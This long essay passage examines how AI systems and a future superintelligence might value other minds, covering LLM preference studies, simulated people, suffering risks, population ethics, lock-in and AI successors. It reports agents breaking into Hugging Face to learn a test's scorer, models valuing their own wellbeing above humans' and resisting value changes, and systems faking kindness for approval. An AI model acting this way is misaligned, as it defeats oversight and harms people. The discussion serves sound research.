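Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are constants for that country. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a single life in the other. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans. The same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

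But the curve can make a small bias look large. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is e<sup>0.5/*a*</sup>. When *a* is 1, a life in the favoured country is worth about 1.6 lives in the other. When *a* is 0.2, which means that the model's choices depend less on how many lives are at stake, the same difference in *b* gives a rate of about 12 to 1. A rate of ten to one could therefore come from strong favouritism, or from slight favouritism in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

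This result could also come partly from forcing the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it ranked the countries much as before. When a fifth point was added in the middle for "no preference", it chose that point for every pair of countries. Someone who has to choose between two identical mugs may always take the one on the left, but that doesn't show they would pay more for it.

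This explains a preference between equal numbers of lives better than it explains an exchange rate, because a model that picks one Japanese life over five American ones isn't breaking a tie. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so they haven't shown that the ten-to-one figure would disappear. A biased model could also have learned to give the neutral answer because developers would reward it. But the study's result makes it much less likely that GPT-4o has a settled preference for saving some nationalities before others.

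### The same model in different jobs

How much a model values different lives also depends on what it is writing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) repeated part of the *Utility Engineering* experiment with five models and 50 outcomes. The outcomes included deaths prevented in seven regions, groups of 100 cats, bees or elephants saved, sums of money, AIs gaining computing power, and nuclear war. Each model chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no writing task. This experiment and a related one on how models rank countries produced more than 1.2 million choices.

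The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average similarity of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, which stayed above being in debt. But about 61% of the outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, so a model that treated one outcome as worth four of another in a school essay might treat it as worth ten in a Reddit post.

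The models' rankings of animal outcomes were among the least stable. The rank of an animal outcome changed significantly in about 34% of comparisons between tasks, compared with 24% for human lives and 7% for world events such as nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the least consistent, and its typical exchange rate varied by a factor of 3.7. So more capable models aren't necessarily more consistent, even if larger models look more coherent when researchers always ask in the same way.

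This matters because *w* is also an exchange rate, between the welfare of others and everything else a system pursues. If *w* fell by the same factor of 2.47, the satiable machine that kept about fourteen galaxies and gave away the rest would keep at most one more, since ln(2.47) is about 0.9. Some pairs of outcomes varied far more, by a factor of 38 or higher in the most extreme 5%, but even a factor of 38 would leave the others with only about four fewer galaxies out of a billion. For a system with a hungry goal, or one still fighting for control, a change of this size could decide whether anyone survives. The calculation also assumes that the system gives weight to others' welfare when the choice is real.

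### Whether the preferences do anything

If a model really preferred saving elephants to saving bees, it might work harder when elephants were at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between outcomes, including saving people of different countries and religions and animals of different species, and found rankings about as coherent as those in the earlier work. They then entered the models in imaginary competitions to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

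Each pair had one entry written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one written for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other models judged the entries without knowing which was which. Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance.

The models could have done better work, since their entries won 77% of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. What the sponsor would fund also affected their work. When the money would go to a harmful cause, their entries won only about 40% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So a trained aversion affected the work, but the models' own rankings of whose lives to save did not.

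The models may have preferences and still work equally carefully for every sponsor, as a good translator might for a cat shelter and a donkey sanctuary while having a favourite. They also may not have believed the sponsor was real. *Utility Engineering* gives some evidence that preferences guide open-ended answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would rescue from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But these are still questions about what the models prefer, and they don't measure effort.

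The rankings in these experiments don't yet look like final goals, because they seem to have little effect on the models' other behaviour. GPT-4o's apparent favouritism towards other AIs is therefore poor evidence that a successor would sacrifice people for them. Likewise, a model that ranks saving lives near the top may not be disposed to save lives. More independent systems might connect their preferences to their actions more closely, which would make their rankings stronger evidence of how they would act.

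### Character by design

Developers try to influence how their systems value other minds. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it deals with and the people its actions affect, and to take account of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. Much of the rest of the document concerns conduct, such as honesty and support for human oversight. Anthropic is trying to give Claude a *w* above zero, along with habits that would protect people if that fails.

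The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a 2026 benchmark in which users ask a model to break a duty, either because doing so would have good results or because someone badly wants it. In one scenario, a doctor wants to bypass the rules to get a child into a cancer study. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with only 24% of the requests to break a duty, and recent Claude models were the most rule-bound of those tested. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three models that scored the answers, including its own, by majority vote.

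A system can follow rules without caring about anyone. It could refuse the doctor's request, for example, only because such refusals earned approval in training. Still, weaker minds living under a superintelligence might be safer if it followed rules against killing or deceiving than if it acted from kindness, which could lead it to turn them into hedonium. But rules mostly forbid actions, so a system that kept every rule might never teach anyone anything or create a single happy mind.

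A system may also break the rules when it is pursuing something else. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Forethought argued in March 2026 that AI character matters. One reason to agree is that present systems already advise people and help write software, and later ones may do much of the work of designing their successors. If the systems doing that work are honest and considerate, people have a better chance of noticing a mistake before a superintelligence exists. Character would then affect the outcome even if the superintelligence inherited none of it. The argument is weaker if the systems only appear considerate, because they could pass on quite different goals without anyone noticing.

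### Values that would have to last

More tests of the same kind wouldn't necessarily tell us which of these it is. Suppose that a system either cares about people or only wants approval. Each kind answer changes the odds between the two like this:

new odds = old odds × P(kind answer if it cares) / P(kind answer if it wants approval)

Suppose a system that values other minds and one that acts kindly only to win approval would each give the kind answer 99% of the time. Even a million kind answers would then leave the odds between them unchanged. Only a situation in which the two would behave differently can help. The most informative test would give the system enough power to do without anyone's approval, but nobody can safely arrange that. Researchers can try to imitate such a situation, but a system that recognises the imitation still has a reason to behave well.

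A model could also care sincerely now and stop later, since developers keep retraining their systems and a superintelligence might retrain itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to have their values changed, which fits Bostrom's expectation that agents protect their final goals. That would be good news if the goals were kind and settled, but the models that Trhlik and colleagues tested weighted human lives differently depending on what they were writing. Such a system would first have to decide which weights to protect, and we can't predict its choice any better from its answers in a school essay than from its answers in a Reddit post.

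## Would the minds it made or guided be well off?

Even a kind superintelligence might fail to give the minds in its power good lives, though some might live well by accident under an indifferent one. Much would depend on whether it made them as tools, made them for their own sake, or gained power over minds that already existed, such as ours.

### Simulated people

Anything that wants to predict people accurately has a reason to model them in detail. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares this with modelling an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's mass, engine power and approximate shape, but a more accurate one must also include how air flows over the wings. As the model improves, running it becomes more like simulating a flight. Similarly, a very good model of a woman hearing that her son has died might itself be a person hearing that news.

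"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for moral harm that an AI does through its internal computations. In the example from his 2014 book, an AI simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then destroys the simulations. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about the chapter, lists two other motives. An AI could mistreat simulated people, or threaten to, to blackmail someone who cares about them. It could also simulate people outside its control to make them unsure whether they are the originals or the simulations.

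A superintelligence might be intelligent enough to predict people without simulating them. An insurance company can predict how many of its customers will crash next year without imagining any of them. According to an article on LessWrong, an efficient model might likewise work with a range of possible people at once, but it could still contain enough of a person to be conscious. That person wouldn't have to be the same as the model's subject or feel what the subject feels. Even ordinary tasks can require modeling minds. Reading the instructions on a toaster oven, for example, involves working out what their writer meant.

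An AI could also make many models of each person. Suppose it runs 1,000 models of each of eight billion people for one minute, to predict how they would react to some news. It would create about 15 million years of experience, made up of lives that each lasted one minute.

### Running all of human history

Bostrom estimated in 2003 how much computing it would take to reproduce every human mental life so far. About 100 billion people have lived. If they lived for 50 years on average, which is 1.6 billion seconds, and a brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, the total is

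10<sup>11</sup> × (1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>16</sup> ≈ 10<sup>36</sup> operations

According to PBS's *Are we living in someone else's fantasy?*, a planet-sized computer might carry out 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. At that speed, it could reproduce all of human mental history a million times a second, and the survey of eight billion people would take it about five trillionths of a second.

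The estimate is a count of operations. To conclude that those operations would produce minds that feel anything, we have to assume that the right computation produces consciousness on any hardware. If consciousness requires living cells, the simulated people would feel nothing, however accurate the simulation is.

We also have to assume that 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second are enough for a conscious brain, but this matters much less. If a brain needed a billion times as many, simulating all of human history would still take the computer only about 17 minutes. Not everyone in a simulation would have to be conscious, either. PBS quotes Bostrom as suggesting that some could be "shadow-people", with just enough detail to fool the others. If 999 in every thousand people were shadow-people, each history would still contain 100 million minds.

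If simulated people are conscious and can't tell that they are simulated, we might be among them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* imagined a world with 63 billion simulated humans and seven billion apparently real ones. Anyone in that world should be 90% confident of being simulated, so people there who didn't care about mind crime would probably be dismissing minds like their own. This argument won't persuade people who think programs can't feel anything, because they know that they feel things and can infer that they aren't programs.

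### Digital workers

*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence (2016)* describes a research team whose members are emulations of the best AI scientists. Their owner copies them a hundred times, speeds them up so that they do years of research in weeks, and periodically resets them to a rested state. Their lives could be pleasant. If people work best on the morning after a holiday, the owner could always reset them to that state. But each reset also erases everything they have experienced since the last one, and people who consider that a kind of death wouldn't want such a life.

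Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, quote a much bleaker scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book. A worker runs on a steep treadmill, and its next break will be its death, 49 years away. Bostrom was arguing that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this holds only if economic pressure happens to favor the workers' wellbeing.

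Competition could make even a small difference in productivity decisive. Suppose firms with happy workers grow by 1% a month and firms with anxious workers grow by 2%. If they start out equal, the firms with anxious workers will be about a thousand times as large after 700 months. A superintelligence with no rivals could keep its workers happy without being outcompeted, but it would need to be more than slightly kind to do so. Sparing humanity might take only a trillionth of its resources. If happy workers produced 1% less, keeping them happy would mean giving up ten billion times as much.

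A superintelligence that designed its workers from scratch could also choose what they felt. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor think it might be the simplest way to do so. They also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory of emotions. In her theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away in fear, while positive ones encourage more open-ended activities, such as play, that help animals build skills, strength and friendships. A superintelligence that wanted to stay in control might have little use for workers who built up resources of their own, so it might make them able to feel fear but not joy.

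This is speculative, because a warning signal might serve the same purpose as pain without hurting anyone. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which would notice a problem by feeling slightly less wonderful. An indifferent designer would build such minds only if they worked at least as well as minds that feel pain.

### Parts that can't complain

Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, by Brian Tomasik, concerns processes too simple to say that they are unhappy, which a worker robot might be able to do. In programming, a subroutine is a piece of a program that does one job, such as sorting a list of numbers. Tomasik uses the word for any part of a larger system that takes an input, processes it and passes on the result. He thinks some fairly simple subroutines may be slightly conscious, and he is very undecided about how much moral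 weight they would deserve.

A system can be well off even when its parts aren't. Philosophers have imagined the people of China imitating a brain by sending each other messages over walkie-talkies. If the system as a whole were conscious, it might be happy while the people running it were miserable. In the same way, a simulated paradise might depend on processes that suffer without its inhabitants ever feeling it.

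It is hard to tell even whether things are going well for a subroutine. Tomasik describes 20 programs that write to the same part of a disk, one after another. If we describe each program as wanting its own pattern to stay there, at least 19 fail. If we describe each as wanting only that the disk hold some pattern, they all succeed for as long as the disk works. The choice between these descriptions seems arbitrary, so a count of frustrated subroutines may depend more on how the person counting describes the programs than on the programs themselves.

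Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) leaves future generations to decide whether such processes matter and how to count them. A careful superintelligence would want an answer before running them in huge numbers. The LessWrong article describes one possible safeguard, a "nonperson predicate", which is a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for many programs that aren't people, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for one that is.

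A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this requirement but be useless, because it would rule out every good model of human behaviour. According to the article, a useful test is likely to be very hard to find. Asking an AI to find one might also cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent, because the AI might create conscious minds while working out what consciousness is.

### Astronomical suffering

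A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering there has been on Earth. Suffering could reach that scale even if most minds were happy. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a million of them had a terrible life, that would be 10<sup>19</sup> minds, or about a hundred million for every human who has ever lived.

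Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of a large project, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering that occurs without anyone's intervention. An indifferent superintelligence would mostly cause the first kind. It has no reason to check whether its tools are conscious, whereas a kind one would look for unconscious tools or give up some experiments. The indifferent system could therefore make many more minds than the kind one to do the same work.

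A kind superintelligence might still make more minds overall, because it might create enormous numbers of happy ones for their own sake. Tomasik adds that a utopia could contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories would, because human-like minds are complicated and factory robots might not be. But a paperclip maker could still end up with more of them if it ran many simulations of evolution to study alien life.

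The wrong sort of kindness could also do great harm. Sotala and Gloor point out that a machine that cared only about humans might ignore suffering in every other kind of mind. Designers might also tell a machine to give each living human a planet or a galaxy to use as they like, and some of those eight billion owners would be cruel.

A machine that cared about total happiness might deliberately build robots that suffer, to settle the galaxies sooner. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay loses 10<sup>14</sup> possible lives. A month spent designing painless robots would then lose about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible lives, so a machine that took the figure literally might decide against the delay.

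However, a superintelligence that cared about suffering and had no rivals could end most of it. It could stop sadists, end the competition that favours anxious workers, and forbid games whose characters feel their injuries. Some suffering could be avoided without much kindness. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming, for instance, if growing meat from cells became easier. Similarly, an indifferent superintelligence would use tools that suffer only if they did the job with the fewest resources.

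Carl Shulman offers another reason for hope. Suppose a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain in minds designed purely for one or the other. A civilisation that used 1% of its energy to make pleasure and 0.01% to make pain would then produce a hundred times as much pleasure as pain this way. Even a weak preference for pleasure could therefore outweigh a good deal of cruelty in the total. This would not help the minds in pain, and nobody has established the assumption that pleasure and pain take equal energy to produce.

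Designers could try to build in a safeguard in case they fail to give a machine good values. Sotala and Gloor suggest a modest fallback goal that takes over if the main one doesn't meet certain safety criteria. Designers would have to choose it carefully, because a goal of reducing suffering could let other superintelligences blackmail the machine by creating some. Yudkowsky has suggested keeping a complete description of human values out of the machine. If the machine were maximising such a description, a single change of sign could make it bring about whatever we would hate most.

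All this shows that there are several routes to astronomical suffering, but not how likely they are, and Sotala and Gloor give no probabilities. The routes that need only indifference seem more worrying than those that need malice, because they can lead to suffering that nobody wants.

### Should it create happy minds?

A superintelligence might instead make minds because it thinks their lives would be good. Whether that gives it any reason to make them is a central question of population ethics, which studies choices about who will exist and how many. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, so each extra happy life makes the world better. Person-affecting views start from the idea that something can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about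 making happy people.

A creator who was completely neutral about which lives to create could make people who were bound to be miserable, and almost nobody accepts that. Many people therefore believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life but that there is no duty to create a happy one, a view known as the asymmetry. Christoph Fehige and David Benatar go further and hold that a new life is neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated wishes at all.

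| View | Excellent lives | Lives barely worth living | Miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Create as many as possible | Create them if the resources can't produce more welfare another way | Avoid them, unless a greater amount of happiness depends on them |
| Strict person-affecting view | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Asymmetry | Optional | Optional | Never create them |
| Fehige and Benatar | Optional only if nothing in them ever goes badly | Never create them | Never create them |

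On the total view, a creator might have to prefer a huge number of lives barely worth living to a smaller number of wonderful ones, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Whether a superintelligence that held this view would have to make that choice depends on how much energy happiness takes. Suppose it has 1,000 units of energy. A mind whose life is barely worth living has a welfare of 1 and uses one unit, while a blissful mind has a welfare of 100 and uses 20. The superintelligence could support 1,000 minds of the first kind, with a total welfare of 1,000, or 50 blissful minds, with a total of 5,000, so it should make the blissful ones. If each blissful mind used 200 units, it could support only five, with a total of 500, and should make the minds with lives barely worth living instead.

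Neutrality about happy lives is hard to state consistently. Suppose a creator can make Ann with a welfare of 5, make her with a welfare of 10, or not make her. If each version of Ann is exactly as good as no Ann, the two versions must be exactly as good as each other. But it is clearly better for Ann to have 10. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who thinks it remarkably difficult to find an acceptable theory that captures this kind of neutrality.

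Choices between different people are harder still. If the creator can make Ann with a welfare of 5 or Bob with a welfare of 10, and it makes Ann, nobody can complain, because Ann would otherwise not exist and Bob never does. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A superintelligence choosing among designs for minds would face it almost every time, so a strict person-affecting view would give it very little guidance.

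The asymmetry could also rule out more than its supporters intend. If miserable lives count against a project and happy ones never count in its favour, nobody should start a project that might produce a single miserable life. With 10<sup>25</sup> minds, even an excellent designer would make some miserable ones. Supporters could say that a project's happy lives can make up for its miserable ones but are no reason to start it. They would then have to explain to the miserable minds why the happiness of others makes up for their misery.

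### Super-beneficiaries and copies

In 2021, Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that some digital minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, could get far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Such a mind might run a thousand times as fast as a brain, and so experience a thousand years in each calendar year. If it also enjoyed its time ten times as much as a human does and used a tenth as much energy, it would produce 100,000 times as much welfare from the same energy. On the total view, a superintelligence should give the energy to the digital mind rather than to humans.

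Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The digital minds would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be immensely rich by present standards because total resources would be so much larger. Like Bostrom's preserve in the Milky Way, this arrangement would be good for humans, but it depends on somebody wanting to offer it.

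The timing of the bargaining also matters. Before any super-beneficiaries exist, someone who believes in the asymmetry sees no need to create them. Once they exist, they have interests like everyone else, and humans might lose even a fair contest with them. A superintelligence that wanted to look after humans would do well to settle our share before any super-beneficiaries exist.

A creator that followed the total view, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, would work out which mind produced the most welfare per unit of energy and fill the universe with copies of it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes how this prospect has troubled MacAskill. Under his alternative, saturationism, the first lives with a given kind of experience add a lot of value, later lives of the same kind add less and less, and their total value approaches a ceiling.

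Suppose the first life of a certain kind is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on. However many copies the creator makes, they are worth less than 2 in total, while ten very different lives are worth nearly 10. This gives the creator a strong reason to make varied minds. But the trillionth copy enjoys its life as much as the first did, and might not agree that its life adds almost nothing.

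Suffering is a serious difficulty for saturationism. If the badness of suffering also levels off as the amount grows, a trillion tortured lives could be hardly worse than a billion. If it doesn't, a tiny chance of immense suffering can outweigh everything else, which is the kind of result MacAskill was trying to avoid. He acknowledges the problem, according to Cosmos Institute.

Cosmos Institute objects that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, not because variety is valuable in itself. This idea goes back to John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living". It implies that no theorist can work out in advance what is worth wanting. That is a good reason for a superintelligence to make minds that can change their plans, but it would still need some other way to decide how many to make.

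### Creating a world and leaving it to evolve

A superintelligence could create a world and let minds evolve there instead of designing them. The philosopher Gary David O'Brien (2022) considers how humans might attempt a version of this by sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that complex life will eventually develop. He argues that we have strong moral reasons not to do so, because of the suffering that wild animals would probably endure there.

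Simple arithmetic supports his worry. If a pair of frogs lays 4,000 eggs over a lifetime and the population stays the same size, about two of the offspring live to replace their parents and the other 3,998 or so die first. Many of those die as eggs and presumably feel nothing. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten, and how bad that is depends on how much a tadpole can feel. The survivors' lives might make up for this on the total view, but couldn't on the asymmetry.

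A superintelligence could make intelligent minds directly, so it couldn't defend running evolution on the grounds that there was no gentler way to produce them, as someone might defend the history that led to us on Earth. It might still run evolution to learn how often intelligence arises, or in the hope that separate civilisations would have ideas it had missed, but it would again be using the animals as tools.

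### When help overrides those it helps

Minds that already exist have wishes of their own, and a superintelligence might think some of those wishes foolish. Suppose eight billion people face the same decision and each has a one in ten chance of getting it wrong, while a superintelligence has a one in a hundred chance. If it leaves people alone, about 800 million choose badly, but their mistakes are scattered and the others can learn from them. If it makes one choice for everyone, the expected number harmed falls to 80 million. That seems a strong argument for overriding people, but it means accepting a one in a hundred chance of harming all eight billion at once.

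In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way for an AI to help people without simply obeying them. The AI would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, and then act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gives him box B overrides his request but gets him the diamond he wants. Soares had a similar standard in mind when he refused to grant fish their present wishes.

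Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to stop the AI more easily than agreement could start it. But his proposal gives animals, aliens and digital minds no say of their own, so they are safe only if humans would care about them on reflection. It also does little for someone whose present wishes conflict with those of the wiser person she might have become. To work out what billions of people would want after long thought, the AI might have to simulate them thinking, which could itself be mind crime.

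The extrapolation could also go wrong. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they feared the drugs caused improper dreams. A machine that gave such values too much weight could make people suffer while believing it was carrying out our wishes. Sotala and Gloor, following Bostrom, call this kind of failure "flawed realization". They warn that a nearly right goal may lead to much more suffering than one unrelated to us, because a machine that only makes paperclips, for example, has no views about how people should live.

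The opposite policy is to leave people alone. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, which says that we have met no aliens because they deliberately avoid us and have set aside our part of space as something like a nature reserve. In a perfect reserve, the animals wouldn't know they had keepers. A superintelligence that behaved like this would let a civilisation develop in its own way and would avoid the mistakes of clumsy helpers.

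A superintelligence that refused to interfere in a civilisation would protect the civilisation but not the people in it. It would have let smallpox kill about 300 million people in the twentieth century, even if it could have cured the disease. It would also have allowed slavery, because non-interference leaves slaves to their owners. And it would still decide how far the civilisation could expand, so people who wanted to settle another star might find that it intended to use that star for something else.

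Bostrom imagines parents who could legally inject their child with a wish to take over the family farm. After the injection, the child really wants to farm. An AI that extrapolated the child's wishes would probably conclude that farming was right for the child, and one that never interfered would let the child farm. Neither policy deals very well with the parents' power to change what the child wants. A guide with that power over other minds can make almost any treatment agree with their wishes, so those minds also need some protection for how their wishes form.

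Asking a created mind whether it is happy wouldn't settle whether it is well off. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study of people living in slums who reported being more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. One woman had lost two daughters but still took joy in her surviving son and her marriage. Her satisfaction was presumably genuine, but few people would conclude that the slum was good enough. A superintelligence could make people far more satisfied than that, in far worse conditions, by changing the people themselves.

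Parents who refuse the serum also leave their child's happiness unprotected, because the child may choose a career that makes it miserable. They will still influence the child in other ways, by taking it out to the fields and praising its first potatoes. Most people think this is acceptable because the child can still say no. Bostrom's 2024 draft gives another example. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with people who have all asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. A superintelligence could treat our wishes that way in most matters, though the example is less helpful if one of the passengers is freezing.

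A mind that doesn't exist yet has no wishes to override. Its maker has to give it some starting point, and a mind that wanted to farm from its first moment wouldn't have lost an earlier ambition to be a dentist. That makes designing a mind easier to defend than injecting a child, but it also makes contented servants easy to produce. The maker could give them the ability to reconsider and to leave. Some would then come to dislike lives they would otherwise have enjoyed, and the maker would have to decide whether their freedom justified that.

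## How do the answers change what the long-run future is worth?

The value of the long-run future depends on how a superintelligence treats other minds and on how long that treatment lasts. For example, a superintelligence that let its minds leave might change that policy a century later, in which case its first decision would matter mainly to the minds alive before the change. If nobody could ever change the policy, that decision would affect every mind that lived afterwards.

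### How long an attitude could last

Suppose the future lasts a billion years, and each century there is a fixed chance that something overturns how a superintelligence treats other minds. If the chance is 1%, its initial treatment of them lasts about 10,000 years on average, a hundred-thousandth of that future. If the chance is one in a billion, the initial treatment is 99% likely to last the full billion years, so it matters about 100,000 times as much.

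Human regimes don't last like this, because rulers die, heirs disagree and scribes make mistakes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (dated October 2022 on Forethought's site), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these obstacles. Software doesn't age, and several copies can correct each other. Suppose each of three copies has an independent one in a million chance of getting some detail of its goals wrong between checks. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two copies fail at once, which has a chance of about three in a trillion.

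A perfect record of a goal doesn't settle how to apply it. For example, a machine told to protect persons will meet kinds of mind its makers never thought of. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that an institution could keep the original system and consult a fresh copy of it about hard cases. They think an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless something from outside stopped it.

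This is an argument that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this century could be the most important ever. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it drew on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller paper. But the stakes can remain high even if lock-in is unlikely. If a superintelligence's attitude has only a 10% chance of lasting a billion years, its expected duration is still at least 100 million years.

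### Four futures and three outlooks

Here are four ways the long-run future could go. In the first, a benevolent superintelligence looks after humanity and fills other galaxies with minds that live well. In the second, it leaves people the Earth and uses everything else for some purpose that involves no feeling. In the third, humanity dies out and a rich civilisation of happy, conscious AIs takes its place. In the fourth, humanity dies out and a superintelligence relies on vast numbers of tool minds that suffer.

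The table scores these futures under three outlooks. A human-centred outlook counts only how humans fare, an impartial one counts everyone's happiness and suffering, and a suffering-focused one counts almost nothing except suffering. An empty universe scores zero. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the three columns use different scales, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Future (illustration only) | Probability | Human-centred | Impartial welfare | Suffering-focused |
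|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent stewardship | 20% | 100 | 100 | −1 |
| Humanity spared, the rest used indifferently | 50% | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction with a rich AI civilisation | 20% | 0 | 60 | −5 |
| Vast numbers of suffering tool minds | 10% | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| **Expected value** | | **65** | **22** | **−11.2** |

Each expected value is the sum of the scores weighted by their probabilities. On the impartial outlook, for example, it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 22. The same prospects look good to someone who cares about people and worse than nothing to someone who cares about suffering.

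The impartial score of zero for sparing humanity is rounded. All eight billion people live, which matters as much as it ever did, but sparing them settles what happens around only one of perhaps 10<sup>22</sup> stars. There could still be paperclips, happy minds or tormented ones around the others. If the machine that spared us also ran tool minds that suffered nearly half as badly as those in the last future, this future's score would fall to −44 and the whole impartial total would drop to zero.

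Expected values are more useful for comparing things that somebody could do. Suppose there are three projects, each of which would move five percentage points of probability from one future to another:

| Project (illustration only) | Human-centred | Impartial welfare | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get AIs that would have replaced people to spare them and give up their rich civilisation | +4.5 | −3 | +0.25 |
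| Make a machine that would only have spared people benevolent | +0.5 | +5 | −0.05 |
| Turn suffering tool minds into a rich AI civilisation | 0 | +8 | +4.75 |

The outlooks differ most on the project that saves people. With these scores, the project is a loss on the impartial outlook, because it fills galaxies with unconscious machinery instead of happy AIs. Someone could accept that and still think it wrong to let everyone die, since there is more to ethics than adding up outcomes.

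Changing the probabilities changes the expected values in the first table, but it doesn't affect the second unless a future's probability falls below the five percentage points a project would take from it. If the chance of suffering tool minds were only 2%, the project aimed at them could gain at most 3.2 on the impartial outlook, and making a machine benevolent would be the better choice. The score for a rich AI civilisation matters more, and people disagree a great deal about what it should be. If such a civilisation felt nothing, its impartial score would be zero, saving people would no longer count as a loss, and the other two projects would tie at 5.

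### Is an AI successor worth having?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. He thinks it is arrogant to assume that our form of intelligence should be the one that lasts forever. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him and a *New York Times* report about Google co-founder Larry Page. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. When Elon Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

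Neither man's remark gives a reason to expect the successors to be any good. Humans may well not be the final form of intelligent life, but whatever replaces us won't necessarily be an improvement. The kind of intelligence that is best at winning a contest for resources may not be the kind that lives best.

Daniel Faggella, who writes and runs events about what should come after humanity, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. An AI doesn't qualify just by being cleverer than we are, so his view supports handing control only to some AIs and requires a way to identify them.

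Paul Christiano offered a stricter test in 2018. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what humans want. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to produce at least 90% as much value as the AI that does what humans want. He was asking mainly about the other stars and galaxies, not about what would happen to people on Earth.

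He thinks people are too quick to compare AIs with children. It would be just as accurate to compare them with the companies we create, and few people would be happy to see an automated PepsiCo spread through the universe maximising something like profit. He also thinks an AI can deserve kindness without deserving power. We ought not to mistreat a conscious AI, but that doesn't mean we should be glad about whatever it does with a galaxy. He worries that developers will soon be able to make systems that are extremely good at winning sympathy, and that anyone who hesitates to hand over control will look like a monster.

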